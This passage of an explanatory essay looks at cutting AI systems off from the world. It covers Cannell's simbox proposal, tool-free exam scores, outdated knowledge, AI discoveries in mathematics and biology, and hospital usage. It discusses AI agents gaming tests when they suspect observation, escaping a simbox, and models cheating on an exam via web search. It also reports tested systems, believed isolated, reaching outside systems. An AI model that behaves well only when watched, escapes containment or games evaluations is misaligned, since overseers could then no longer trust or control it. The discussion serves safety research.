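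| The combination of a particular safe | Everything except the combination | No |

The bread example is probably the best guide to practical science. Theory narrows the options, and people find the rest by trying things and writing down what worked. If a filter removes those records, a system can't easily work out what they contained unless it has a laboratory or a very good simulator.

This is why filtering may work for some time even if the reader's objection is right. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. We would expect the opposite if bigger models were filling in the gaps. But their largest model was tiny by current standards and could hardly reason. O'Brien himself now says that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and that developers of open-weight models also need ways to stop a model from using dangerous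 information it reads.

### Raising an AI in a world without computers

A more ambitious proposal is to withhold the whole modern world. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, suggests raising AI agents in simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes, to find out whether they treat others well. The agents would grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without realising they were in a simulation, and would probably lack even the concepts needed to suspect it.

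Cannell starts from the fact that engineers test cars and nuclear weapons in simulations, and he thinks a powerful AI is probably more dangerous than a nuclear weapon. An AI that knows about its tests may behave well just to pass them. In a simbox, information would generally flow only outwards, so the human judges could watch the agents and inspect their thoughts while the agents learned nothing about the judges.

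In the final test, one agent gains enough magical power to control its world. It can either sacrifice itself to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever without them. Researchers would test many designs this way and keep the ones that produced kind agents. They would then use a successful design to train an AI for the real world.

Setting the simulation in a world of magic would keep computers out of it. The world's physics would make them impossible, because minds there would not be made of matter. Agents could still become dangerously powerful, but they could not get the idea of a simulation from a machine.

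Simulating the minds would take most of the computing power. Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, provided they shared most of their memories and skills. If too many agents in one world seemed like copies of each other, the researchers could spread them over many worlds. Simulating the landscape would take less computing power, since video games already generate huge worlds and work out the details only where a player is looking.

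The main objection is that a world rich enough to produce general ability may reveal its makers, while a simpler one may not produce that ability. For example, if the agents had to invent a language and a culture, they might need an impractically long time, and the judges might not understand the result. If they learned from human books, someone would have to remove every reference to the modern world, and later facts have leaked even into models trained on old texts. Old books could also suggest to the agents that their world isn't real. Plato, writing more than 2,000 years before anyone built a computer, described prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality.

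The size of the world creates a similar problem. A village may show whether an agent is cruel to its neighbours, but not how it treats foreigners or what it would do with a planet's resources. But a larger world gives a capable agent more chances to notice something odd, such as details that appear only where someone is looking.

The objection is weaker against using the simbox as a prison than against using it as a test. An agent would need to know something about the computer outside or the people running it to escape, and a carefully made world might contain no clue about either. But an agent could spoil the test just by suspecting that someone was watching. People in many cultures have believed in gods who watch and judge them, without knowing anything about computers. An agent with a similar belief might give up its life for the others because it expected a reward.

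A good result would also be evidence about the design rather than about the AI that people eventually used. That AI would learn from human data, so it would know about computers, its makers and perhaps the simboxes, while the agents in the test knew about none of these.

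## What does a trained system lose when it is cut off from the world?

Most isolated systems will probably have learned about computers, AI companies and the rest of the modern world, because their builders will start from a model already trained on text about them. If a hospital copies such a model onto its closed network, the system keeps everything it learned from human data, but it can no longer look things up, find out what has happened since its training, or test an idea outside its own computer.

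### The same exam with and without tools

Developers come close to measuring the value of looking things up when they give a model the same exam with and without tools such as web search. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of how Anthropic used the test, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model got 56.8% right without tools and 64.7% with them. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists the scores DeepSeek reported for a version of its V4 Pro model as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. Without tools, Anthropic's model lost about one in eight of its correct answers, and DeepSeek's lost more than one in four.

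These figures probably overstate what an isolated system would lose. Anthropic's model could search the web and open pages, which requires a connection. It could also run code and work through up to three million tokens, with software compacting its earlier work every 50,000, and an isolated system could do the same. Such a system could use a few lines of Python to find that there are 664,579 prime numbers below ten million, but it would need a library to work out what a damaged Roman inscription says.

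The published scores don't separate these two kinds of help. A developer would have to run the exam a third time, with code but no web. If Mythos Preview scored 60% on that version (an invented figure), code would account for 3.2 points of its gain and the web for the other 4.7. An isolated system could recover some of the web's share too, from a large archive stored locally, such as the text of English Wikipedia, which fits on a memory stick.

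Web search can also help a model cheat, since people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked sites known to carry these discussions, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site. Anthropic (2026) lowered the score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more cases of cheating. Any cheating the checks miss makes the web look more useful than it is.

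In some subjects, a strong model needs neither tools nor the internet. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI system took the International Mathematical Olympiad without either, in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the student contestants. Scientific American reports that it solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

### How knowledge goes out of date

The exam's questions have settled answers, so the scores are little help in judging how a model's knowledge goes out of date. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A model whose training text ended in August would still answer that the problem is unsolved, as confidently as before.

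Some kinds of fact age much faster than others. If a share d of them changes each year, the share still true after t years is

(1 − d)ᵗ

Suppose 20% of government ministers change jobs each year, but only 2% of hospitals move. After five years, a system that has learned nothing new would be right about 33% of the ministers and 90% of the hospitals. Access to a clock would help a little, because the system could work out that its list of ministers was probably wrong, but it still couldn't name the new ones.

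Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2021 that language models got worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it was written, and that making the models bigger didn't solve the problem. The models trained only on old books had the same difficulty with later events.

A system without news also makes worse forecasts. Researchers often score forecasts by the average of

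(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored about 0.21 without search on questions from forecasting websites. Their own system, which searched for news articles and used some extra training, scored about 0.18, and the combined forecasts of people on those sites scored about 0.15. Search and training together therefore closed about half the gap between the model and the crowd. Current models may do better both with and without search, but nobody can reason their way to an election result that depends on a scandal they haven't heard about.

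### Mathematics, where the check fits in the box

A theorem doesn't go out of date, and a computer can check its proof. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. Lean runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, so an isolated system can use it to check proofs.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. It published complete Lean proofs of all ten, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

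Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published far more results and checked a smaller share of them. It released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had tested on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

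About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 didn't.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it published them. One contained a sign error that ruined its central argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. The company revised fourteen others, partly to repair proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un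 error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even a correct Lean proof may not prove what the paper claims, because Lean has no way to compare the code with the paper. If a paper claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean code proves this only for even numbers below a million, Lean will still accept the code. The mismatch reported in the Navier–Stokes solution is milder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

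Lean also can't check whether a result is new or whether anyone will care about it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* makes this point about the October collection. A boxed system with a good library could check whether a result was new as of the date the library ends. It would have more trouble explaining its work to people. The paper on Navier–Stokes is 166 pages long, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very hard to get any human understanding from it.

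The work on Navier–Stokes didn't begin in isolation either. OpenAI said that on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, had been solved. It then set its model to work on all those still open. The rumours didn't contain a proof, but they suggested that an attempt was worth the expense. A sealed system with thousands of open problems in its library would have to decide for itself which ones to work on.

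### Biology, where the check is outside

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory methods. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction.

About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that the copies narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems down to 20. One copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA around the gene for an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system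 that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

A boxed system could have done nearly all of this work with a copy of the DNA databases and an archive of papers, but it could not have run the experiments. Human scientists carried those out, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* explains, and found that the virus turns the row of repeats into a series of distinct short RNAs. No one yet knows what the enzyme system does for the virus, and no outside scientist has formally reviewed the paper. Further database searches might suggest possible functions, but someone would have to test them.

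How much Claude found by itself is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year ago, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located unaided. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

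Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team couldn't see those conversations. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues add in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the transcripts show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the repeats during the search, but it doesn't completely rule out an influence from Mestre's drafts, since a model that had read the drafts might be readier to find such repeats interesting. Still, two groups can easily reach the same conclusion from the same public data, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar system.

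The proteins Claude designed to stick to particular targets are a simpler example of the difference from mathematics. Anthropic says the designs worked against 14 of 15 targets, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested them. An isolated system could have produced the same designs, but it wouldn't have known which target it had failed on. This may be why most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, as Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* puts it.

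### Will a shortage of real-world data slow AI research?

The difference between mathematics and biology matters to the debate over whether AIs could soon design better AIs with little help. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thinks the need for data will slow progress. AI research takes skills such as choosing promising experiments, managing many projects at once and running enormous computer clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed suspects that even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, wore a camera and described their work aloud, recording enough data would take months, the first attempt to train on it would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

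People who supply training data have similar doubts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. Some of these teach a model to resist attacks hidden in text. To build them, he needs experts in such attacks, and there are few. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects models to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Sceptics also compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because each trial on a real road is slow and can hurt someone.

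Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks coding and mathematics may be enough to get past this. Closed loops work well in both subjects because a program can check the answers, and AI companies employ plenty of experts in them. If an AI used its coding and mathematical skills to invent a more efficient way of learning, it could then pick up other skills from much less data. Davidson knows such efficient learning is possible because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

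Another point in his favour is that AI research is unusually easy to do in isolation, because an experiment on a new training method is itself a computer program. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, but a system with enough hardware could train a thousand small models overnight and compare their errors.

But a model can measure a lower error without being more useful to the people who work with it, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects AIs to get very good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also doubts that thousands of similar AIs would help much more than dozens, since they would tend to suggest the same things.

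Lambert refers to Amdahl's law, a formula about computers that work in parallel. It can also show what Reed and Davidson disagree about. If a share p of the work becomes n times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose an AI does its share of the research 100 times faster than people, and everything else has to wait for outside data. The research as a whole goes 4.8 times faster if 20% of the work has to wait, and about 34 times faster if only 2% does. Reed thinks this share is large and hard to reduce, while Davidson thinks a better learning method would shrink it.

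Nobody has measured that share, and it probably depends on the goal. It could be small for an AI that writes code and proves theorems, but it is likely to be much larger for one that runs a factory, especially if Sutton's "big world" hypothesis is right and no simulator can capture everything the factory might do. Even optimists accept that some answers take time. Transformer notes that it might take an AI 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

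### What users tell the system

An AI system that people use still receives input from them, even if its builders have cut every other connection. Every question contains information about the person who asked it, and most contain some about the world. The builders may also be wrong to think they have cut the other connections. In 2026, several AI laboratories found that systems they were testing, and had believed to be isolated, had reached outside systems.

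If 200 people at the hospital each typed 20 messages of 50 words in a day and pasted in two 3,000-word documents, the system would receive 1.4 million words: 200,000 from messages and 1.2 million from documents. In five days, it would receive at least as many words as a child hears in a year. At five bits a word, the rate in the sentence about the nan's horse, a day's text would come to seven million bits.

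A single raw webcam picture has slightly more bits than that, but the system would learn far less from it. The documents might mention a new drug, a change in the law or the name of the current health minister. A six-word correction such as "they withdrew that drug in March" updates an outdated fact. The system can also learn things that nobody meant to tell it. If forty staff ask about the same rare symptoms in one afternoon, there is probably an outbreak.

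People also type their best ideas into chatbots. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used OpenAI's chatbot, among other AI tools, while working on Navier–Stokes. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they later alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports Buckmaster's more general worry that mathematicians may have supplied useful information without knowing it. Mestre has the same worry about his enzymes. Nobody has shown that either model learned from these conversations, but a company that trained on its users' messages could pass on what they contained.

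A system that learned only in context would keep very little of this. A new treatment guideline would help only while it stayed in the context, and 1.4 million words is nearly two million tokens, so a model with a context of a million tokens could hold only about half of one day's words. In practice, most systems keep each conversation separate, so the copy that answers one nurse has no access to what the other thirty-nine people asked, and none of the copies detects the outbreak.

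A system may also fail to draw a conclusion from text in its prompt. GPT-3.5, for example, could identify Paris from its distances to other cities after fine-tuning on them, but not from a prompt containing them. Current models can reason for much longer before they answer, so they would probably do better.

The hospital could let the system keep notes and search them later, without changing its weights. Notes would preserve the withdrawn drug and perhaps the outbreak, provided the system had identified them as worth recording at the time. Summarising a long conversation has the same weakness, because the summary may omit a detail that seems trivial at first but matters later.

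Alternatively, the hospital could fine-tune the model on its stored conversations every month. The model would then pick up a good deal of recent news without a connection. It would also pick up the staff's mistakes and gossip, and would have no outside source to check them against.
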